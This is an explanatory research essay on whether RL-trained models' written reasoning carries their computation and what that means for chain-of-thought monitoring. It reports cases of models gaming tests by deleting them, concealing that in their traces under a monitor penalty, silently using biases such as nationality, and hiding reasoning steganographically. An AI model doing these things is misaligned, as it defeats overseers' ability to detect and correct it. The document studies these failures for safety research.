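The activation shift looks inside the network while the text stays fixed. Let $v$ be the average difference in a middle layer's activations when the original model reads the same responses in think mode and in no-think mode. Let $\delta$ be the average change that training causes in no-think mode. The shift is

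$$\alpha=\frac{\langle\delta,v\rangle}{\|v\|^2},$$

so 0 means no movement towards think mode and 1 means as much as switching the mode would produce. The 8B model moved a little over half of the way. It also changed by about as much in other directions, so the resemblance to think mode is not the whole of what training did.

### Turning up the update

A model that learned new methods of its own might also write longer and more reflective responses. Zhu and colleagues therefore intervened in the 8B model. They first took the change in the weights that training had produced, $\Delta W$, and multiplied it by a factor $c$ without any further training:

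$$W=W_0+c\,\Delta W.$$

| Factor | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Responses with a closing marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 7,700 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 57.2% | 10,500 | 6% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 14,200 | 19% |
| 3 | 72.2% | 19,200 | 51% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 28,400 | 41% |

The closing marker is the token that ends a thinking section. In no-think mode the template has already closed that section, so the model doesn't need to write the marker, and the original model never did in 1,260 responses. The scaled models wrote it in 443 of 2,520 responses. It appeared exactly once in each of those 443, typically 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in think mode. The text after it often began with the same words that open a final answer in think mode. This pattern is hard to explain if the scaled models had learned a separate way of reasoning.

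The best scaled model came close to the original model's 74% in think mode, but none exceeded it. At larger factors, more responses hit the length limit and accuracy fell. Zhu and colleagues tried the factors on the same 90 problems they used for their reported results, so the best score is probably slightly too high.

An early checkpoint provides even better evidence. After 15 training steps, the model's accuracy was 19.4%, hardly better than before training. Multiplying that small update by 7 raised accuracy to 68.3%. Fifteen steps are very unlikely to have taught the model to solve half of these competition problems, so they had mostly found a direction of change that brings out an ability the model already had.

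### Swapping activations and attention heads

The second intervention exchanged a small part of the activations between the trained and the original model. At each layer, Zhu and colleagues identified eight directions that best distinguish think mode from no-think mode, using only the original model and 128 training questions. While one model wrote a response, the other read the same tokens. At every position, they replaced the writer's component along those eight directions with the reader's:

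$$h_{\text{writer}}\leftarrow h_{\text{writer}}+QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{reader}}-h_{\text{writer}}),$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the eight directions. Everything else in the writer's activations stayed as it was. They repeated the swap with two control sets, the eight directions in which no-think activations vary most and eight random ones.

| Directions swapped | Trained model, with the original's component | Original model, with the trained one's component |
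|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 18.9% |
| Think directions | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| Directions of greatest variation | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| Random directions | 41.7% | 21.1% |

Swapping the think directions removed 75% of the trained model's gain and gave the original model 50% of that gain. (The unswapped scores differ slightly from the earlier ones because the researchers sampled new responses.) Each figure is based on 180 responses, so the smaller differences mean little, but the think directions account for 30 of the trained model's correct answers.

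The transfer is stronger evidence than the removal of the gain, because the original model kept its own weights and still solved more problems when eight numbers per layer came from the trained model. Any training that made responses longer would probably change these directions, and undoing the change would shorten the responses again, whatever the model had learned.

In the third intervention, Zhu and colleagues traced how the template keeps a model in no-think mode. The empty thinking section consists of four tokens, and information from them can reach later positions only through attention. The 8B model has 1,152 attention heads, and about 90% of them give these tokens less than 1% of their attention. Blocking attention to these tokens in the 5% of heads that attend to them most moved the original model's activations 0.78 of the way to think mode. Doing the same in an equal number of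 randomly chosen heads moved them only 0.03 of the way.

Reinforcement learning acted through some of the same heads. Replacing one head's output in the original model with its output from the trained model reproduced 44% of the shift caused by training. That head was in the top 0.2% for attention to the empty section, so training apparently weakened the signal that thinking is over. These measurements are of activations on fixed text, not accuracy, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for how much of the gain it explains.

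Another result from Zhu and colleagues suggests that leakage is not the full explanation. They pushed the original model towards think mode by adding a multiple of a think direction at one layer, without any reinforcement learning. At half strength, its responses contained as many reflection words as the trained model's, but its accuracy was 29%, compared with 43% for the trained model. The push may be cruder than training. The trained model may also have learned to use its reflection better, and the quarter of the gain that remained after the swap is consistent with that.

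### Why does a reward for answers bring the thinking back?

The reward has no term for thinking. To find out why training still made responses more reflective, Zhu and colleagues examined the advantages that GRPO assigns. They sampled 20 responses from the original 8B model to each of 256 training questions, in groups of five. Among responses to the same question, the correct ones resembled think mode slightly more, by an average of 3 percentile points. GRPO makes correct responses more likely, so each update slightly favours the more reflective ones.

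The difference was largest, at 5.9 points of win rate, in groups with only one correct response. These groups usually come from hard questions, and GRPO gives their single correct response the largest advantage, 1.79, compared with 0.45 for each correct response in a group with four correct.

To test the effect of this signal, the researchers took a single gradient step from the original model. The step moved the activations towards think mode by 0.0075, on a scale where 1 is a full switch. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, the step moved the activations 0.0022 the other way, and when they reinforced all responses equally, it moved them by only 0.0006. The movement therefore depends on which responses succeed. The same kind of selection made long traces more common in models trained on mixed demonstrations, where a long trace succeeded twice as often as a guess. Here the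 difference is small, so its effect has to build up over many updates.

### When does the reasoning stay unwritten?

Qwen3 models reasoned explicitly in no-think mode even before training. The original models wrote 2,500 to 3,000 tokens per response, far more than an AIME answer needs, since it is a whole number from 0 to 999. The template closes the thinking section, so the model writes its steps in the rest of the response. Reinforcement learning then made those steps longer. A developer who counted only the tokens inside the thinking section would wrongly conclude that the model had become much better at answering without thinking.

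*Think or Not Think* (2025) also prevented models from moving their reasoning elsewhere in the response. It fine-tuned models that read images and text, using a prompt that asked for only the answer and a reward given only if the whole response matched the correct label. A response with any written reasoning therefore earned no reward. On visual perception tasks such as image classification, this worked as well as reinforcement learning with written thinking, or better. Small models in particular often wrote poor reasoning, and training them to rely on it held them back.

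A model probably gains little from writing out its reasoning on tasks like these. Recognising a flower from a photograph takes a lot of computation, but few of the intermediate results would be useful as words. Writing is probably more useful for long multiplication and competition mathematics, because later steps depend on earlier results.

Even where written reasoning would help, a reward can bring it back only if the model still writes it sometimes. In Phan and colleagues' user simulator, training the model to imitate chat messages had already removed most of the written reasoning, and reinforcement learning did not restore it.

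A template therefore keeps reasoning implicit if the response has nowhere else to put the steps, if written steps don't raise the reward, or if the model has stopped producing them. Otherwise it mostly determines where the steps appear. Repeating Zhu and colleagues' training with a reward that accepts only the bare number would show how much Qwen3 can improve without writing out steps. The improvement would probably be much smaller than 26 points, because most of Qwen3's gain in the original training seems to come from recovering think-mode behaviour, which depends on long responses.

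## Does the written reasoning still carry the computation, and what does that mean for oversight?

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, rewarding correct answers made responses more reflective because reflective responses were correct slightly more often. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, so it reinforced steps that merely accompanied a correct answer as much as steps that produced it. A model may therefore go on writing steps it no longer needs.

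Whether the written reasoning carries the computation matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning traces. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and reasoning text. A system is monitorable to the extent that such monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. Reading the trace can fail because the model did not use the reasoning it wrote, or because it left out information the reader needed.

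### Text that outlives its use

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), a LessWrong post, argues that many steps in a trace are useless leftovers from training. Its author had expected reinforcement learning to make traces efficient, with every token serving a purpose, but now sees it as a much cruder method that samples some responses, scores them, and makes everything in the high-scoring ones more likely.

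The main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications and is rewarded according to a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Early in training, a trace that mentions nationality as a reason for approving a Canadian usually leads to a rewarded answer, so such traces become more common. The same rewards also strengthen a direct connection inside the network from nationality to answer. Once that connection works as well as the written reason, mentioning nationality no longer raises the reward.

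Barzilai and colleagues' task-advantage ratio makes the argument more exact. It is the chance of success with a choice divided by the chance without it. The numbers here are invented.

| Stage of training | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that mention nationality | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Success with the mention | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Success without it | 50% | 85% | 99% |
| Task-advantage ratio | 1.80 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
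| Successful responses that mention nationality | 31% | 43% | 50% |

The gap between the first row and the last causes the change in each round. It starts at 11 points and ends at zero, after which the outcome reward no longer changes how common the mention is. The post uses this to explain an Anthropic result. A model took a multiple-choice test whose prompt leaked the expected answer, and it often made up another reason for choosing that answer. Reinforcement learning on outcomes slightly raised the share of traces that mentioned the leak, but the share soon stopped rising.

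Selection can also suppress mentions of the true reason for a decision. Andy Arditi and colleagues, who ran the loan experiments, tried several hidden rules. If the rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income, a model that mentions income will probably use it correctly. If the rule is to approve only those with a negative net income, treating positive income as a reason to approve leads to wrong answers. Suppose traces that mention income then succeed 30% of the time and the others 50%. The ratio of success rates is 0.6, so training suppresses mentions of income, and a model that later learns the rule will follow it without writing it down. Across the attributes they tested, Arditi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tended to increase mentions of an attribute if using it was associated with correct answers before training, and to reduce them if it was associated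 with wrong ones.

A trace like this is misleading, even though it contains no coded message or plan to deceive. The post explains an OpenAI experiment the same way. In that experiment, a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When OpenAI rewarded only the outcome, the model wrote a short trace about deleting them. When OpenAI also penalised any mention of this, the model wrote a long, apparently sincere attempt at the task and then deleted the tests anyway. On the post's account, the model still wrote such attempts because they had once been useful and no part of the reward trained them away.

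If the reward doesn't favor one kind of trace over another, smaller influences, such as GRPO's treatment of length, can still change the mix of traces after training converges. In Phan and colleagues' user simulator, the remaining reasoning almost disappeared. The post therefore goes too far in saying that the mix is fixed forever at that point.

### How much did the loan model need its trace?

If the trace is vestigial, the model should answer nearly as well without it. Arditi tested this by forcing the trained model's response to begin with its recommendation. One version kept the original instructions to reason first, and the other used instructions to give only a recommendation.

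| Condition | Agreement with the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Normal response with a trace | 99.5% |
| Forced answer, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Forced answer, instructions without reasoning | 81.3% |

The post concludes that the model can usually do the computation internally, and that it loses points because the situation is unfamiliar. The second claim has some support, because changing the instructions to match the forced answer recovered 7.7 of the 25.9 lost points.

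The first part is less impressive than it looks because there are only two possible answers. If half of the applications deserve approval under the rule, guessing scores 50%, and the forced answers keep 48% or 63% of the trained model's lead over guessing. The model can therefore do much of the task without writing out its reasoning, but its rate of disagreement with the rule also rose from one in 200 to about one in five.

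The remaining loss could have a different cause. A footnote in the post mentions that a model might learn to put an indicator in the trace when an applicant is Canadian, then use it when answering. The text would look irrelevant to a person, but the model would be relying on it. Swapping traces would distinguish the explanations. If the model received an American's application with the trace it had written for a Canadian, its answer would often reverse if the trace contained an indicator, but would stay the same if the trace was vestigial. A few rounds of training on forced answers would also show whether unfamiliarity caused the loss.

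### Would a length penalty remove it?

One reader of the post objected that its examples come from special conditions. In some, the input differed from anything in training, and in others, such as OpenAI's experiment, the reward depended on more than outcomes. The reader expected useless text to mostly disappear if developers pushed hard for short traces, rewarded only outcomes and tested on familiar inputs.

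The author largely agreed, and had already said in a footnote that a penalty might produce a trace made up almost entirely of useful tokens. In the invented example above, the late stage is a tie, and even a tiny penalty per token would break it. But the author advised against such a penalty because it would also reward steganography, which here means hiding reasoning in text that reads as something else. Paraphrasing each sentence during training might prevent that.

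In the reply, the author also argues that a length penalty would probably lead the model to write no trace at all in the loan task, since it can make the decision in a single pass. This would eliminate the vestigial reasoning, but also everything a reader might learn from it. The existing trace at least records what once accompanied success, and the author compares it to a fossil, which is informative about the past even when the animal has changed.

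The length penalty makes traces more efficient but doesn't make them reveal more about the model's computation. It appeals to developers who pay for every token, and they can easily miss the harm to oversight because accuracy doesn't fall.

### Why hard problems should still need written steps

Deciding a loan under a one-line rule is a very easy task. Korbak and colleagues' argument that a reasoning trace serves as working memory applies to harder problems, which require too many dependent steps for a single forward pass.

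Complexity theory suggests which problems these might be. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, including finding the best plan in a Markov decision process. Planning many moves ahead is also what an overseer would most want to see. Experiments with finite groups by He and colleagues and the limits of stepwise internalisation support the complexity argument, although both come from small models.

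The network's limited depth is a good reason to expect that traces on hard problems contain computation the answer depends on. Written reasoning can be vestigial only where the network can do the work within its depth, which is why a result about loans may not carry over to a proof or a long programming task. But which problems count as hard depends on the model and can change. The limit also applies to the length of the whole series of steps, so a trace can still omit important considerations.

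Suppose a model needs 30 written lines of arithmetic to work out whether an applicant can repay a loan, but it also rejects Americans whose finances are borderline. Erasing the arithmetic would ruin the model's accuracy. But the applicant's nationality is in the prompt, so the model can use it in the last forward pass without writing anything about it. If the model rejected a borderline American, a reader would find 30 correct lines and no sign that nationality decided the case.

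Necessity and informativeness can therefore come apart in both directions.

| | The trace shows what decided the answer | The trace leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs the trace | Running products for a long parity | Repayment arithmetic, with nationality used silently |
| The model could answer without it | "Canadian, so approve", from a model that would approve anyway | General remarks about creditworthiness |

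In the lower left cell, the reason given is true, but the text did not produce the answer. A reader would still learn something correct, which may be good enough for oversight as long as the written reason and the internal process continue to match.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026) gives a general explanation of why a trace can fail to show what drove the model's answer, even when the model depends on that trace. The paper describes the trace as an intermediate representation that the model learns because it helps to produce a high-reward output. A monitor uses the trace for a second task, predicting some property of the model's behaviour. Whether the trace transfers to this second task depends on whether the two tasks need the same information. In the repayment example, the reward requires correct arithmetic but a monitor needs to find the bias,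 so the transfer fails even though the trace fully serves its original purpose.

Traces are still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that monitoring traces works better than monitoring actions alone in practical settings, and that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer traces were typically more monitorable. Vestigial text adds length without information, so it would weaken that relationship, but evidently not enough to reverse it.

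### How much can a frontier model do without writing?

The necessity argument supports oversight only on problems beyond a model's no-CoT ability, meaning the difficulty of problems it can solve without writing out steps. AISI tracks this ability and several others in pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

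According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, AISI measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

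Both numbers estimate difficulty, not the length of a hidden chain of thought. A student might spend 35 of the 40 minutes looking for an idea that the model recognises at once from similar problems, after which only a few steps remain. A 40-minute task that consists of steady calculation could still be too hard for the model without written reasoning. But given these figures, a reader can no longer assume that a competition problem is too hard for a model to have solved before it wrote anything.

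Such tests also have to make sure that the model writes no intermediate steps. Turning off a thinking section would not be enough, since the Qwen3 models in Zhu and colleagues' study wrote thousands of tokens of working in no-think mode. A test that forces an answer may instead underestimate the model's ability, because it puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, as in the loan experiment.

OpenAI has studied where no-CoT ability comes from. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability, no-CoT ability and controllability (how well a model can control what its trace contains when asked to).

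| What changed | Effect in the OpenAI study |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Better reasoning without written steps |
| Some changes of architecture | Better reasoning without written steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the trace |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase control over the trace |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

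$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Bigr).$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity in every new model because models with lower perplexity tend to be better at nearly everything.

This may also improve unwritten reasoning. People leave out much of their working when they write. If a page contains $47\times83=3901$, a model can predict the digits of the answer well only by doing some of the multiplication before they appear. Pretraining rewards the model for working out such results in time, but not for writing steps that the page omits. A large body of text also contains many easier problems from which a model can learn the component steps, much like the graded questions in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

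draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that base models with lower perplexity become models with greater no-CoT ability. The post presents this as cause and effect. That is probably right in part, but newer models tend to differ from older ones in size, data and design all at once, so a correlation across models can't separate the causes. The post's practical request, that all frontier laboratories publish how no-CoT ability changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done, doesn't depend on the answer. Outsiders could then see how quickly the range of problems that need a trace is shrinking.

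If pretraining is a main cause, developers have no simple setting to turn off. They can avoid looped architectures or length penalties by losing some efficiency, but to avoid better text prediction they would have to give up much of what makes a new model worth building.

A model with good control over its reasoning trace could leave a consideration out, even if it needs the rest of the trace to reach its answer. AISI asked models to reason while omitting specified content, and ifeng reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when told to omit content, and AISI gave no figure for how often they do so in ordinary use. The difficulty with long traces is encouraging for oversight, because the hardest problems presumably require the longest traces.

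The OpenAI researchers call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out the reasoning it actually used, as in the lower left cell of the table above, and a model that could control its trace may never do it. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

### What OpenAI has said about recurrent depth in Astra

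The looping reported in Astra, also known as recurrent depth, raised the worry that OpenAI had gained the extra ability by hiding more of the computation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, the head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist. Shlegeris did not know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models, but he was alarmed that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence. Greenblatt feared a natural progression towards models that reason almost entirely in internal vectors.

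OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded in several posts. They included the factor-of-two comparison with GPT-4's depth that *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes. He also said that monitoring traces could become harder, but for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes", according to Fortune (2026), and that OpenAI would share more details of the architecture later. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, likewise attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence, Gizmodo reported. In its documentation for Astra, OpenAI promises not to accept a further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit", but doesn't define the limit.

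Pachocki's claim about depth is useful because it rules out the arrangement that worries Greenblatt most. It is less useful as a measure of what the model can do, because a model can become much better at unwritten reasoning while its depth hardly changes. AISI's estimate of no-CoT ability rose nearly sevenfold between the best earlier model and Astra, while depth, by Pachocki's account, has at most doubled since GPT-4. Depth limits how many operations a network can do in sequence, but a better-trained network may come much closer to that limit. It can also do more in parallel, or need fewer steps because it recognises more patterns.

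The claim that architecture is not the reason now also needs some qualification. In a study two months later, OpenAI listed some architectural changes, along with lower perplexity, as improving reasoning without written steps. That is consistent with Pachocki's words if he meant that monitoring would get harder even without such changes, but not if he meant that architecture makes no difference. Outsiders cannot work out from these statements how much of Astra's 40 minutes comes from recurrence and how much from pretraining.

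Raschka considers looping a tiny change to the architecture. He points to Nanbeige4.2, a small open model whose developers found that two passes through the network gave the best trade-off. More passes helped very little and made training much slower and more expensive. If that held for large models, cost alone would discourage the escalation that Shlegeris fears. But this is one result from a model with about 3 billion parameters, and a company with a better training method might find four or eight passes worthwhile.

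The amount of computation a model can do without writing it down depends heavily on the type of recurrence. Running a 50-layer network twice gives 100 layers of computation between one readable token and the next. If the network instead feeds its top vector into the next position, as in the full-bandwidth design described at the beginning, an unwritten result can pass through all 50 layers at every position. Over a trace of 10,000 tokens, that is up to 500,000 layers in sequence. The trace would still look normal, but the model would no longer need to use it as working memory. Sheffield and colleagues argue that their measure of opaque serial depth separates such designs well from today's models, even heavily scaled-up ones, and recommend tracking it. Publishing a model's opaque serial depth would be more informative than publishing a ratio to GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI withheld when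 it released the model.

### Are looped and latent models harder to monitor?

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran the first systematic test of monitorability in looped models. They used eight tasks from the MonitorBench benchmark, in a standard version and under stress. With deeper looping, monitorability under stress fell on certain logic, science and engineering tasks. These are called "cue answer" tasks, which suggests that their prompts contain a cue to the answer. On other tasks, deeper looping had a weaker effect or one in a different direction.

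They also compared looped models with ordinary ones of matching size or depth, and found no evidence in either comparison that looped models are systematically less monitorable. If a network has 22 blocks and runs them twice, an ordinary network with 22 blocks has the same size, and one with 44 has the same depth. If the looped model were less monitorable than the first but not the second, the loss would come from its extra depth rather than from looping itself. The results of both comparisons are mildly reassuring about looping a few times.

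It is weak evidence about Astra, whose design is not public, and about models with much deeper recurrence. The mixed results also fit the distinction between whether a model needs written reasoning and how informative that reasoning is. A model can easily use a cue in the prompt in a single pass, so it can leave the cue out of the trace whether or not its layers loop. Extra depth should matter most on tasks of intermediate difficulty, which a shallower model could solve only by writing out its reasoning.

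With latent reasoning in the style of Coconut, a monitor can read only the answer and whatever words surround the vectors. Shen and colleagues translated CODI's vectors and got the correct intermediate results for 75% of the solved three-step problems. That is a good result for research on short arithmetic, but it is a poor basis for supervising an agent, since the translation could be wrong where it matters and there is no written version to compare it with. Wei and colleagues' decoder learns during training to write out each vector's step, and it might help if developers kept it for monitoring. But it learned from correct steps in short problems, and monitoring would require it to be reliable on reasoning for which nobody has a correct version.

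### Can training make traces more informative?

An outcome reward scores an informative trace and an uninformative one equally if both lead to the right answer. Adding a length penalty favours shorter traces, and penalising any mention of a forbidden strategy favours traces that don't mention it. Anwar and colleagues propose a separate training stage to make traces monitorable.

Bakker and Anwar's summary of the work says that this stage rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output, in the sense of mutual information. One standard form of that quantity, for a question $X$, a trace $C$ and an output $Y$, is

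$$I(C;Y\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(Y\mid X,C)}{p(Y\mid X)}\right].$$

It measures how much better one can predict the output after reading the trace than from the question alone. Suppose approval and rejection seem equally likely from a loan application, but after reading the trace, a reader can predict either decision with 90% accuracy. The trace then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the decision, out of a possible 1. General remarks about creditworthiness that fit both decisions equally well carry none.

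The method doesn't need labels for good and bad behaviour, and it doesn't use a monitor in training. Training without a monitor avoids the danger in OpenAI's test-deletion experiment, where a model trained against a monitor stopped writing down what it was about to do.

Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on three sets of models whose traces had become less monitorable, through compression of the traces, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. It improved monitorability in all three. The compression result matters for the argument about length penalties because it shows that shortening traces can remove information and that later training can restore much of it. On models with undamaged traces, the method helped monitors predict unsafe responses on three benchmarks. It also helped probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. More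 of the reasoning also became relevant to the final answer, unlike vestigial text, which loses its relevance.

Repairing damage that researchers have just caused may be easier than improving a trace that was never informative, so the results on undamaged models are more important. A trace can also meet the objective without explaining the decision. The single word "approve" carries the full bit of information about the decision but gives no reason for it, and a private code could carry as much. Anwar and colleagues recognize the danger of a private code, and say that such training should avoid making models better at selectively controlling how legible their traces are. For the loan model, the most useful test would be whether its traces begin to mention nationality, because a monitor needs to detect the bias as well as predict the decision.

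The order of training stages may also matter. If a developer trains a model to write informative traces and then returns to rewarding outcomes alone, informative and uninformative traces that lead to the same outcome will again earn the same reward, so that reward would do nothing to keep the traces informative.
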